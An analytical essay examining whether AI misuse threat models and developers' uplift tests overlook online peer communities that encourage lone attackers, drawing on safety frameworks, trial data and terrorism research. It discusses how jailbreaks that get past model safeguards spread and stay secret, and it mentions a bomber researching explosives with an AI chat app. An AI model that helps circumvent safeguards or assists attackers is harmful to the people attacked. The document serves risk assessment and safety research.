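# Lone attackers and online communities in AI misuse threat models

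## The argument and the terms it needs

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as defrauding or extorting people, breaking into computers, planning violence or, in the most extreme case, building a weapon that could kill a great many people. Developers of the most capable models test for such uses before release, and much of the testing measures how much further a malicious person or small team would get with the model than without it. The community argument is an objection to this framing, on the grounds that many offenders belong to loose online communities that teach them, applaud them and push them on, so the danger of a tool depends partly on who shares it and who is watching.

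A hypothetical novice wants to seize strangers' social media accounts and demand money for their return. He has never done anything like it, and he has a chatbot to help him. The chatbot refuses some of his questions and answers others badly, and after two failed attempts he loses interest. In a second scenario, he has the same chatbot but also belongs to a chat group of 200 people who share what works and cheer results. One member has already posted a wording that gets an answer, and another explains why his first attempt failed. The group most admires a member who posted a screenshot of a payment last week, and the novice wants to be admired too. He makes ten attempts instead of two, and by the end he is picking richer victims. A test of the novice alone with the chatbot would give the same result in both scenarios, so it would miss the group's effect.

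The example assumes two claims that the argument has to prove: that groups like this change people who were not already set on harm, and that the chatbot adds something the other 199 members could not have supplied.

### Uplift and its baseline

A misuse threat model describes who might use an AI system to do harm, how, with what resources, and where the system would help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing the "who" by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. All six are capacities, and there is no separate attribute for the wish to do harm or what feeds it. The taxonomy therefore suits a test of what somebody could do with an AI model, but it helps less in judging how many people will try.

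Uplift is how much AI increases a person's or group's ability to do harm. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express it as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means AI gave no help. If the person could not do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the closest scrutiny. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

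Any such figure depends on the baseline, which is the help an attacker would have without the AI system, such as web search, manuals or other people. Researchers commonly use the open internet as the baseline. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study too small for statistically significant results, subjects attempted a complex biology procedure using either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT o1. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and neither baseline explicitly includes other people.

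For the novice in the chat group, most of the baseline comes from other people's help. Suppose that alone, with web search, he would succeed in 2% of his attempts, and that a chatbot raises this to 6%, an uplift ratio of 3. Suppose that in the group, advice from members gets him to 8% without a chatbot and 12% with one, a ratio of 1.5. The chatbot adds four percentage points in both settings, and the group member who uses it is twice as likely to succeed as the isolated user. Someone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the chatbot matters less in the group, while someone comparing only final success rates would attribute the group's contribution to the chatbot. Zhang describes the general problem of evaluations that assume different attackers as "measuring a delta against a different zero".

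### Who counts as alone

A lone attacker carries out an attack without accomplices at the scene or orders from an organisation, but may still have social ties. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes such people as "self-starting, undirected" and adds that they can now use a chatbot to create their own radicalisers, so the encouragement need not come from a human. Zhang borrows two scales from the threat-assessment researchers Borum, Fein and Vossekuil: "loneness", or how much direct assistance the attacker has from others, and "direction", or how independently the attacker decides. A man who posts his plans to people who egg him on, but gets no practical help and takes no orders, rates as alone on the first scale and arguably as independent on the second, so the scales barely account for his audience.

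A peer network, by contrast, is a loose online community whose members swap knowledge, approval and pressure without a fixed hierarchy. The sociologists Joel Best and David Luckenbill classified offenders more finely, by their social organisation. *Hacks, Cracks, and Crime* (Holt, 2005), a dissertation on computer hackers, sets out the 1994 version of their scheme. The scheme uses four yes-or-no questions, and each class in the table has one more yes answer than the class above it. The examples in the table are invented.

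| Class | Associate with each other | Offend together | Elaborate division of labour | Extended over time and place | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loners | No | No | No | No | A bookkeeper who steals from her employer and knows no other thief |
| Colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Hackers who trade tips on a forum and break into systems separately |
| Peers | Yes | Yes | No | No | Four friends from a chat group who threaten the same victim together, with no set roles |
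| Teams | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A small ransom crew in which one member writes the malware, one breaks in and one negotiates |
| Formal organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A fraud syndicate with managers and departments that runs for years in several countries |

The novice in the group of 200 offends alone, so this scheme classes him and the other members as colleagues, even though they form a peer network in the sense used above. An earlier version of the classification would have treated them differently. In *Social Organization of Deviants and Deviance*, Best and Luckenbill (1978) characterised peers as people who socialise novices, interact a good deal and keep a loose code of conduct, which fits the chat group rather well.

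The type of crime also doesn't determine the class. Holt found that hackers mostly hacked alone and used loose networks to share information and pass norms to newcomers. Romagna and Leukfeldt (2025), in *Hacktivism*, applied the same scheme to 23 networks of politically motivated hackers and classed most of them as peers or teams.

Zhang's profile of attackers has its own scale of organisation, which runs from one to four people up to an institution of a hundred or more. Each step adds some structure, starting with informal leadership, then defined roles, central command and lasting institutional memory. A chat group of 200 with no leader and no roles is large enough for the top tier but has only the structure of the bottom one. Neither Zhang's scale nor Best and Luckenbill's accounts for approval from onlookers.

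### The parts of the risk

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written at the research organisation SaferAI, split the risk from misuse into four quantities. Multiplied together, they give the harm to expect in a year:

expected yearly harm = people who try × attempts per person × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

Suppose 100 people try to extort money through stolen accounts, each makes two attempts a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $10,000. That makes 200 attempts, 10 successes and $100,000 of harm a year. Doubling any one of the four factors (the number of people, attempts per person, the chance of success or the loss per success) doubles the harm to $200,000. Doubling two gives $400,000, and doubling all four gives $1.6 million. Even a 20% rise in each factor slightly more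 than doubles the harm, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

The formula is true by arithmetic, but only if the chance of success is averaged over attempts rather than people. If half of the 100 people make one attempt each with a 1% chance of success, and the other half make three attempts each with a 9% chance, the average person still makes two attempts and still has a 5% chance per attempt. Those averages would give 10 expected successes, but the correct number is 14 (0.5 from the less skilled half and 13.5 from the more skilled half), because the more skilled half make most of the attempts. Averaged over attempts, the chance of success is 7%, which gives the correct total. This matters for communities because a group that rewards results with status may well keep its ablest members busiest.

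The factors can also affect one another. An attack that becomes easier may draw in people who would not have bothered before, which is one reason Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes. In a companion study of cybercrime, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) distinguish "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (larger and better-defended victims). They modelled nine scenarios, using estimates from human experts and from language models standing in for experts, and found no single factor that accounted for most of AI's effect. The estimates are tentative, but they suggest that a trial which gives people one task, with and without AI, captures only part of what AI changes, because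 it measures efficacy but not how many people will attempt attacks, how often, or against whom.

### Four claims

The community argument consists of four claims:

1. Assessments treat the attacker as an isolated person.
2. Attackers who look isolated often have a supportive audience.
3. Such communities cause escalation and do not merely collect offenders.
4. A tool spread among peers therefore changes risk in ways that a test on individuals misses.

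The claim about assessments is that they do not trace changes in the number of attackers to what offenders do to one another. It concerns documents and methods, so anyone can check it by reading them. Saying that assessments consider only solitary attackers, or treat the number of attackers as fixed, would overstate it. Vaccaro and colleagues allow teams as well as individuals in their recommended experiments. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, builds its scenario around "lone wolf" attackers, meaning individuals or very small groups, but it also estimates how many of the people able to make a virus would try. In the scenario with much more capable AI, Righetti doubles that share among science and engineering graduates, from about 0.03 to about 0.06 per million.

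Almost everyone who spends time online has an audience of some kind. The claim about a supportive audience therefore carries weight only if the audience knows about the offending or the plan, approves of it, and makes its approval known to the attacker before the attack.

Escalation is movement by a person or group towards more frequent or more serious offences. Its proposed cause is the status reward, meaning the standing, admission or attention that a community gives in return for proof of harm done. The rival explanation is selection, in which like-minded people find each other, rather than influence, in which peers change one another. Suppose that 20 of the 200 members of the chat group commit an offence in a given year. The group has added no offenders if all 20 would have offended anyway, but has quadrupled the number if only five would have. Counting offenders in the group gives 20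 in both cases, so deciding between the explanations requires knowing what the same people would have done outside it, which is hard to observe.

The "therefore" in the fourth claim depends partly on influence. Even a community that only collected offenders could pass a working method from one member to another. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) describes knowledge of AI spreading this way from cybercriminals to violent extremists, through people who belong to both groups and through tools that some cybercriminals advertise to extremists. Much of this exchange happens in the Com, a transnational set of overlapping online groups engaged in cybercrime, sadistic extortion and offline violence, which includes 764, a group that extorts minors. If selection explains everything else about such groups, a shared tool would mainly raise the chance of success per attempt among people already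 trying. If influence is also real, all four factors can rise together. Belonging to a community could also reduce how much AI helps an attacker, because a novice with 199 advisers may have little left to learn from a chatbot.

All four claims could be right about extortion and account theft and still be misleading about weapons capable of mass killing, where very few people try, few of those could succeed, and one success would do enormous harm. In estimates for a deliberately caused epidemic, Righetti assumes fewer than one attempt a year for every million people with the necessary skill. A boastful community might double the number who try. But if its members talk and the police hear of it, each attempt might be half as likely to succeed, and the expected harm would not change.

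## Who the attacker is in current AI risk assessments

The first claim of the community argument is that assessments treat the attacker as an isolated person. This claim combines three questions that can have different answers: what kind of attacker a developer has in mind when it decides which capabilities would be dangerous, whether its tests measure what a person, a team or the model by itself can do, and whether it estimates how many people would try when it judges the overall risk. A company could name groups as attackers in its policy, test people one at a time and only guess at the number of attempts.

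### The attackers that developers name

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a framework that sets out which capabilities require stronger safeguards. The table compares how Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describe the lower level of danger from chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's baseline comes from its *Risk Report* (February 2026).

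| Developer | Attacker | Baseline | The risk as the developer puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | The public internet | Individuals and small teams become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" |
| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors" | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Greater "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks by non-state actors |

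The claim is wrong if taken literally. Anthropic explicitly mentions groups, and Google's phrase describes resources, so it fits a person or a group equally well. OpenAI defines its novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which sounds like one person, but the risk it links to that novice is more attacks by non-state actors in general. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that covers Californian and European legal requirements, keeps the novice for biology and chemistry, but its middle tier for hacking covers models that substantially boost "small organizations".

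Anthropic assumes a larger attacker in its separate, higher threshold for new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19: a "well-resourced team", such as a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace expertise that the team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This baseline does include help from another person, but that person is a rare expert whom the team recruits rather than one of 199 amateurs sharing what they know.

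Google also uses a scale of attackers from RAND, an American research organisation, to decide how well developers should guard a model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run. The scale has five classes, from amateurs to states. Google judges that the people whom a model would help most with a chemical or biological weapon are unlikely to pose much threat to its weights at the level of the third class. The scale helps a security team decide whom to keep out by ranking attackers by what they can do, but it doesn't measure how many there are.

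All these documents treat a group as a bigger attacker, with more money, skill or people than an individual. Their wording doesn't describe a network whose members each attack alone but get methods and encouragement from the others. Anthropic's "groups" could include such a network, but this would change little because the threshold would still depend on whether the model helps the members build a weapon.

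The frameworks also leave out most of the crimes for which the community argument is most plausible. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its governance framework sets a lower bar, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An extortion ring that took $10,000 from each victim would need 100,000 victims to reach $1 billion, and even then the losses would come from 100,000 incidents. Developers deal with such crimes through usage rules and investigations, and Anthropic (2026) lists scams and fraud among the misuse that its investigators disrupted. Extortion rings therefore show that the frameworks are limited in scope, not that they misjudge the risks they cover.

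### Estimates of how many people will try

A developer can set a capability threshold without knowing how many people would misuse the capability, but it needs at least a rough idea of that number to say how large the risk is. OpenAI's threshold depends on whether a model can help a novice, and OpenAI's concern is that attacks would become more frequent. The size of that increase depends on how many novices would try, and OpenAI gives no figure for this. In its governance framework, OpenAI says that it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm from chemical, biological and cyber risks, but it gives no figures there either.

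Once a model has reached a threshold, Google's reviewers can consider the "historical incidence" of related events, and Google says that safeguards can be weaker if the data suggest that attempts at misuse are unlikely. This is reasonable as long as the past is a good guide. If online communities were drawing in new offenders, the historical count would lag behind, and Google could relax its safeguards because of outdated data.

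Anthropic's February report discusses attackers in more detail, but covers their motives only briefly. For known weapons, Anthropic observes that people with modest resources "sometimes attempt mass murder", and that their reasons aren't always known. It suggests that attempts are rare, without giving a rate, and argues that a pandemic would do so much damage that even rare attempts matter. It cites Righetti's report on bioterrorism, which does estimate how many people would try, to support the view that AI could make such attacks more likely. It also lists "the number of potential threat actors" as something that could lead it to revise its threat model. Anthropic evidently accepts that this number can change, but it doesn't discuss what might change it, such as an ideology that spreads or an audience that rewards attempts.

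Cooperation between attackers comes up mainly with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer questions it should refuse. Anthropic thinks an attacker would most likely get one by finding a powerful jailbreak that is already public. An attacker could also discover one alone, or get one from somebody else, "e.g. on the black market". Anthropic thinks this last route is unlikely because the seller would have to deal only with people who kept the jailbreak secret, even though Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new one. The attacker would also have to be one of those few buyers and risk detection by making the purchase.

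That reasoning applies better to a market than to a chat group. A member who wants admiration may give a jailbreak away, so the recipient doesn't have to make a suspicious purchase. But each person who knows the jailbreak can sell it to Anthropic. If each of 200 members independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given month, the chance that it stayed secret for the month would be about 13%. With five members it would be about 95%. A small, trusted circle therefore poses more of a problem for Anthropic's argument than a large group does. Anthropic pays contractors to look for jailbreaks in private online spaces, and by February they had found no universal ones, meaning ones that work across a range of dangerous questions. The company concedes that the contractors may just not have got into the right places.

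Anthropic also implicitly assumes a lone attacker when it estimates how long an attack would take. It expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that keep working. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the company's second risk report, the blogger thezvi (2026) objects that an attacker might be missing only one or two pieces, in which case a single exchange could help a great deal. Anthropic's assumption fits someone who depends on the model for nearly everything, while someone whose acquaintances had already supplied most of a plan would be closer to the case that worries thezvi. Anthropic acknowledges that brief help might be enough and says its filters would still block short requests, but it is less confident in its safeguards in that case.

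### The numbers in the August report

According to the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August 2026, gave each threat actor a 1–10% chance of attempting to develop a new weapon, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a finished weapon a 5–20% chance of use per decade. These threat actors are well-resourced programmes, and the February report referred to credible evidence that secret ones exist. Thezvi thought the estimates for attempts and use were too low, and asked how many threat actors there were and how many attempts each could make.

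The published figures allow a guess at the answer. Multiplying the three lowest chances gives 1 in 200,000 per actor, and multiplying the three highest gives 1 in 500. The overall estimates that thezvi reports run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times higher than the figures for a single actor, which is what ten actors making one attempt each would produce:

10 actors × 10% attempt × 10% succeed × 20% use = 2%, or 1 in 50

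This is an inference from the arithmetic, and other assumptions could give the same factor of ten. If it is right, the August report does model the number of attackers, as a short and fixed list. A fixed list is reasonable for secret weapons programmes, since few organisations could run one. It would suit a loose online population much less well, because the number of people who try can change, according to the community argument.

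In the same report, Anthropic raised an earlier risk rating because a safeguard had failed, not because of new evidence about attackers. In February, it had called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones "low", with substantial uncertainty. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". It had discovered that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological-weapons filters had not run on platforms where about 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, exchanged messages with its models.

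The episode shows how little a developer can learn about attempts from its own records. Anthropic used a model to search the unfiltered conversations, and staff read the 62 flagged ones that could not be attributed to its own teams or to deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Righetti's starting estimate is about 0.03 attempts a year per million science and engineering graduates, which is 0.0015 a year among 50,000 of them. Doubling the rate gives 0.003, and Anthropic would almost certainly have found nothing in either case. A company can't run a trial large enough to detect a doubling in something so rare, which is a practical reason for testing capability instead.

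### What the tests measure

Many of the tests involve no human attacker. Anthropic has models work through long virology tasks or answer multiple-choice questions, and compares their scores with a threshold or with those of human experts. OpenAI also relies on automated tests before each release. It removes nearly all of the model's refusals and gives it the best available supporting software, to approximate the most that an attacker could get out of it. It uses laboratory studies and expert reviews to check the automated results. These tests don't distinguish between a lone attacker and a group, and a high score would be equally worrying in either case.

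Human uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who don't, address the question more directly. In an early trial, OpenAI's 2024 study, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students used either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4 to answer questions about creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

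Anthropic later ran a trial in which participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, and the other participants could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reports these as uplift ratios of 1.70 and 2.53, both below the threshold of 2.8 for requiring stronger safeguards.

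Opus 4 fell short of the threshold, but not clearly. Its score had an uncertainty of ±13 percentage points, so even if the control group's 25% were exact, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to about 3.0. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards and applied them. It now applies them to every model at least as capable as Opus 4, and runs this kind of trial only on weaker models when it is unclear whether they need the safeguards. The trial results in its February report therefore come from Opus 4, although the report was mainly about the more capable Opus 4.6.

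The trial compared a group that had Claude with one that didn't, and Anthropic's summary doesn't separate the results of people working alone from those of people working in teams. The scores can show what Claude added under the trial's conditions, but not whether it would have added more or less for people who already had advice from one another, which is what matters for the community argument. The small laboratory pilot from 2025 also compared people only by whether they had a chatbot.

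Every participant in Anthropic's planning trial made at least one critical error, one serious enough to make the plan fail. In a harder trial, biologists with PhD-level expertise tried to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average of 1.8 or more would be enough to rule out the more advanced level of danger.

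An average like that doesn't show whether people failed in the same places. Suppose three people each get 6 of 20 steps wrong. If they all miss the same six, perhaps because the model's answers mislead them in the same way, they gain nothing by pooling their work. If no two of them share a mistake, at least two of them have the right answer for each step, and a majority vote would give them a correct protocol. Real people would fall somewhere in between, and they would not always recognise the right answer when they saw it. Developers could learn a good deal by checking how far participants' errors overlap in data they already have.

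More than 100 outside hackers a month test Anthropic's safeguards by searching for jailbreaks in return for payment. Under the company's policy, its own testers aim to surpass "the collective abilities of the participants" at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic thus accepts that many people with an incentive can find what a few would miss. However, the hackers sign non-disclosure agreements and report to the company, so they search in parallel, and the scheme does not require them to build on one another's work as members of a peer network might.

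### How much of the claim survives

Testing a lone novice is the cautious choice when risk is measured by uplift ratio, which gives developers a good reply to the criticism that their tests assume too weak an attacker. A lone novice starts with the least knowledge and help, so a model has the most room to make a difference. The account thief from the earlier example had an uplift ratio of 3 on his own and 1.5 in the group. If a company applied a threshold of 2.8 to both cases, only the test of the isolated novice would trigger stronger safeguards.

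The reply depends on measuring uplift as a ratio. The same novice succeeded in 6% of attempts alone with a chatbot and in 12% with a chatbot and a group. If the company's rule were to act at a 10% chance of success, only the test with a group would trigger it. The harder virology trial used a rule of this kind, since Anthropic looked at how many critical errors remained rather than how many the model had removed. Testing people without a group is no longer the cautious choice when a developer wants to show that attackers would fail even with the model's help.

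A capability threshold can also work without predicting what anybody will do. A developer that installs strong safeguards as soon as its model could let a novice build a weapon is protected however many people want to try. thezvi expects that models will probably make such an attack possible well before anyone carries one out, because so few people want to commit mass murder and such plans are hard to carry out. If so, the threshold gives early warning without a theory of online communities.

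This defence supports the decision to add safeguards better than it supports the decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. "Low" and "very low" are judgements about how often harm will happen, which depends on how many people try. Those judgements become more important when a threshold changes. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers only models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. The safety case for such models depends more on estimates of who will try to cause harm and whether they will succeed.

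Developers' documents already include groups, but as attackers with more resources, and resources may not be the best guide to danger. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic researchers (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), reports patterns in real attacks that challenge the assumption that technical sophistication shows how much risk an attacker poses. The companies may also know more than they publish. Anthropic redacted parts of its February report, including an entire route by which an attacker might get help, and OpenAI maintains threat models that its framework only summarises.

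Developers allow for groups and accept that the number of attempts matters, but their published risk assessments don't consider that attackers might increase that number by influencing one another. This omission may be minor for weapons of mass killing if the few people who attempt such attacks act for their own reasons, but it would be serious if people who appear to act alone have often had an audience beforehand.

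## How alone lone attackers are

"Alone" can mean that nobody else took part in the attack, that nobody helped prepare it, or that nobody else knew of the plan and approved. A man who fires every shot himself may use a gun a friend bought him, and a man who builds a bomb without help may have strangers in a chat group urging him on. The community argument's second claim, that attackers who look isolated often have a supportive audience, is about approval, so it could be true even if most lone attackers got no practical help.

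Practical help mainly raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, and it is the kind of support a chatbot could most easily replace. An approving audience has more influence on whether someone tries. A trial in which people work alone with a chatbot therefore reasonably approximates the situation of an attacker who has admirers but no helpers, although it can't show how many such attackers there will be.

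### What other people knew

Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, examined the backgrounds, social ties and earlier behaviour of 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorism as lone actors. They judged 53% to be socially isolated. Yet other people knew of the attacker's extremist beliefs in 79% of cases, family or friends knew of the intention to commit terrorism in 64%, and somebody knew details of the preparations in 58%. Since 53% and 64% add up to 117%, at least 17% of the sample were socially isolated and still had family or friends who knew what they intended.

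In *End of the Lone Wolf*, Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues (2019) argue that such findings undermine the whole category of the "lone wolf", which suggests a cunning and undetectable killer. Their database of 125 cases covers nearly every known lone attacker in Western Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015. They found that 78% had some outside source of encouragement or justification for violence. Most were careless about secrecy, keeping weapons in plain sight at home and leaving incriminating files unencrypted.

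Many lone attackers had not chosen to be alone. David Copeland, who bombed London in 1999, may have tried to form a neo-Nazi cell before attacking alone. Mohammed Bouyeri, who murdered the Dutch filmmaker Theo van Gogh in 2004, had been a central figure in a jihadist group. Schuurman and colleagues conclude that being alone usually results from failed or broken relationships, often because the attacker had poor social skills or mental health problems.

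Schuurman and colleagues found concrete help with preparation, such as bomb-making advice or a safe house, in just under a third of cases. This is the figure most favourable to AI developers' way of testing, because it means researchers found no such help for more than two thirds of lone attackers. They add that contacts also mattered for learning practical skills, so the remaining attackers did not necessarily work everything out for themselves.

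The 78% figure is weaker evidence of an audience than it looks, because attackers can draw encouragement from someone who has never heard of them, such as a preacher whose recorded sermons they watch. *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America* (Hamm and Spaaij, 2015) collected 98 American cases from 1940 to 2013 and set aside 15 police sting operations, in which the attacker had not really been alone. Of the remaining attackers, 57% of the 38 before 2001 had an "enabler", as did 67% of the 45 from 2001 onwards. But nearly all the enabling was indirect, and for jihadists the enabler was most often Osama bin Laden or the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

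An attacker may also imagine the audience. CNA's *The Role of Extremist Communities in Radicalization* (2026) summarises a study of the attackers at Utøya and Bærum in Norway and Christchurch in New Zealand. All three planned and struck alone but saw themselves as members of a wider community, and they followed other extremists and shared their symbols and slogans. CNA notes that this simulated closeness can last even without online contact. An imagined community can give an attacker a motive and a template for the attack, but the attacker can't get answers or a working jailbreak from it, so these cases support only part of the community argument.

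Estimates of how often attackers reveal their views or plans beforehand, which researchers call leakage, vary widely. The British defence think tank RUSI (2016) found leakage of either kind in 46% of cases. The Department of Justice's *Lone Offender* presents an FBI study of 52 attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. In a quarter of these, at least one other person knew of the planning or preparation, according to the security news site HSToday.

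| Study | What the attacker revealed or others knew | Share of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Schuurman and colleagues | Convictions | 86% |
| Gill and colleagues | Extremist beliefs | 79% |
| Hamm and Spaaij, cases from 2001 to 2013 | Intent, stated or implied | 76% |
| Gill and colleagues | Intent, known to family or friends | 64% |
| Schuurman and colleagues | Violent intent | 58% |
| Gill and colleagues | Details of the preparations | 58% |
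| RUSI | Extreme views or intent | 46% |
| FBI study, as reported by HSToday | Planning or preparation | 25% |

Part of the gap between 58% and 25% for knowledge of preparations probably comes from differences between the samples. The FBI looked only at attacks that took place, while Gill and colleagues also included people who planned an attack but didn't carry it out. Police often stop a plot because the plotter told someone about it, so a sample that includes foiled plots will contain more people who talked.

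None of these figures shows whether the people who knew also approved and told the attacker so. A mother who learns what her son intends may be horrified. In the FBI study, half of the attackers had a relative or associate who sympathised with an extremist ideology, but that doesn't mean the person approved of a particular attack. The studies show fairly convincingly that most lone attackers were not cut off from other people, but nobody seems to have counted how many had an audience that approved and told them so.

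### Isolated in person, connected online

Someone can have no friends in town and hundreds of acquaintances online, which may be why the same people look isolated in one study and connected in another. Binder, Kenyon and Baker-Beall (2022) reviewed the literature in *Lone Actor Terrorism* and concluded that the internet can give lone attackers a substitute network. An FBI review of 20 attackers, described in Police1's *IACP Quick Take*, found that 14 were isolated from their peers and 11 had been in contact with at least one other person of interest to the FBI, so at least five fit both descriptions.

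*Who Commits Terrorism Alone?* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) offers the most direct comparison, between 45 lone attackers and 58 people who committed terrorism in groups. The lone attackers were more socially isolated, seemed to have weaker social skills and had spent less time in settings where they might have joined a terrorist group. But Schuurman and Carthy emphasise that most lone attackers have ties to a wider extremist movement, for example through online platforms. In these cases, the movement inspires people who would have struggled to join one of its cells.

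European Commission researchers (2021) examined what five far-right attackers, including those of Christchurch and Bærum, posted online before their 2019 attacks, and found that all five were embedded in white supremacist online spaces. *Terrorism and the internet* reports that lone attackers in a British dataset were 2.64 times as likely as group members to learn online, but learning online could mean either talking to others or reading manuals alone. In an American dataset of 231 Islamic State cases, more than 80% had interacted online with people who shared their beliefs, but that figure also includes group members.

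Isolated offenders may also be more dangerous. In *The psychological and behavioral effects of social isolation on mass shooters*, Lankford and Silva (2025) compared 56 socially isolated public mass shooters in the United States with 67 others. The isolated shooters killed 9.5 people on average, and the others 6.5. They were also about twice as likely to have sought fame (38% against 16%) and to have shown an interest in past mass violence (50% against 25%). Shooters who were isolated in person thus seem, if anything, to have wanted attention more than the others did. About 30% of them had ties to a hate group or chat room, against 16% of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. The true shares may be higher, because Lankford and Silva assumed there were no chat room ties when they found no evidence of any. The comparison can't show that isolation caused any of these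 differences.

All these samples consist of known attackers, which probably biases them towards sociable ones, since isolated offenders whom the police never identify are left out. Schuurman and Carthy started with about 260 extremists, violent and non-violent, and kept the 206 who met their criteria and whose lives they could reconstruct in enough detail. The second requirement may exclude the loneliest people, because those with few contacts leave few witnesses. Researchers also disagree about who counts as a lone actor. Some include cells of two or three people, which Schuurman and Carthy reject as a contradiction.

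Samples of attackers also reveal little about everyone else. *The Base Rate Study* is a rare attempt to compare lone attackers with the general population, using a survey of 2,108 people. Without such comparisons, a high percentage among attackers is easy to misinterpret. Suppose that 86% of attackers and 2% of everyone else voice extreme convictions, and that one person in a million is planning an attack. Then about one in 23,000 people who voice such convictions is planning an attack. Most people with a radical online circle never attack anyone, so finding that an attacker had one doesn't show that it led to the attack.

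### Three hard cases

On May 17, 2025, Guy Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. He was a lone attacker in the usual sense, since nobody was with him and no organisation had sent him. But the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes a second man, Daniel Park. According to the affidavit, Park sent Bartkus about 180 pounds of an explosive precursor, then stayed with him for two weeks, and the two spent time "running experiments" in a garage. Days before the bombing, Park allegedly paid for another 90 pounds.

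The two had met in fringe online forums through a shared belief that people should not have children (OPB, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, 2025). The US attorney said Park had also tried to recruit others on such forums (NBC Palm Springs, *New Details Emerge About Second Suspect in Palm Springs Fertility Clinic Bombing*, 2025). No court tested these allegations, because Park died in custody that June (Kent Reporter, *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide*).

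If the allegations are true, Bartkus did not prepare alone. The allegations are weaker evidence that he had a supportive audience, since they concern one helper and don't establish that other forum members knew of the plan. Bartkus also researched explosives with an AI chat application three days before Park arrived. But Park allegedly supplied hundreds of pounds of material, which no chatbot could have done. A study that measured what AI added for Bartkus beyond internet access alone would have left out Park, his most important source of help.

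The True Crime Community is an online fandom whose members discuss and celebrate mass killers, and in extreme cases imitate them. CTC Sentinel's *True Crime Community* links it to 21 attacks and plots in 2024 and 2025. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *How the True Crime Community Generates Its Own Killers* counts at least nine attacks and 16 disrupted plots between the start of 2024 and April 2026. ADL's *True Crime Community (TCC)* counts 56 perpetrators or alleged perpetrators.

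Whether an attacker belonged to the True Crime Community is a matter of judgement, because the community has no formal membership. ADL did not count the attackers of a San Diego mosque in May 2026, who knew the community's culture but did not identify as members. By early April 2026, ISD had found no attack that year linked to the community, but *The 'True Crime Community Stoplight Model'* (Herberhold, 2026) uses a model of the community to interpret the February shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died.

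Two school shootings show how an attacker from an online community can become someone the next attacker's audience admires. In December 2024, a shooter killed a teacher and a student at a Christian school in Madison, Wisconsin. Experts told the Arizona Daily Star that the community had helped to radicalise her and that its members now idolise and copy her. In September 2025, a 16-year-old who was active in the community shot two students at a high school in Evergreen, Colorado. He had posted a photograph of the Madison attacker on TikTok, and CNA reports that other users encouraged him in the comments.

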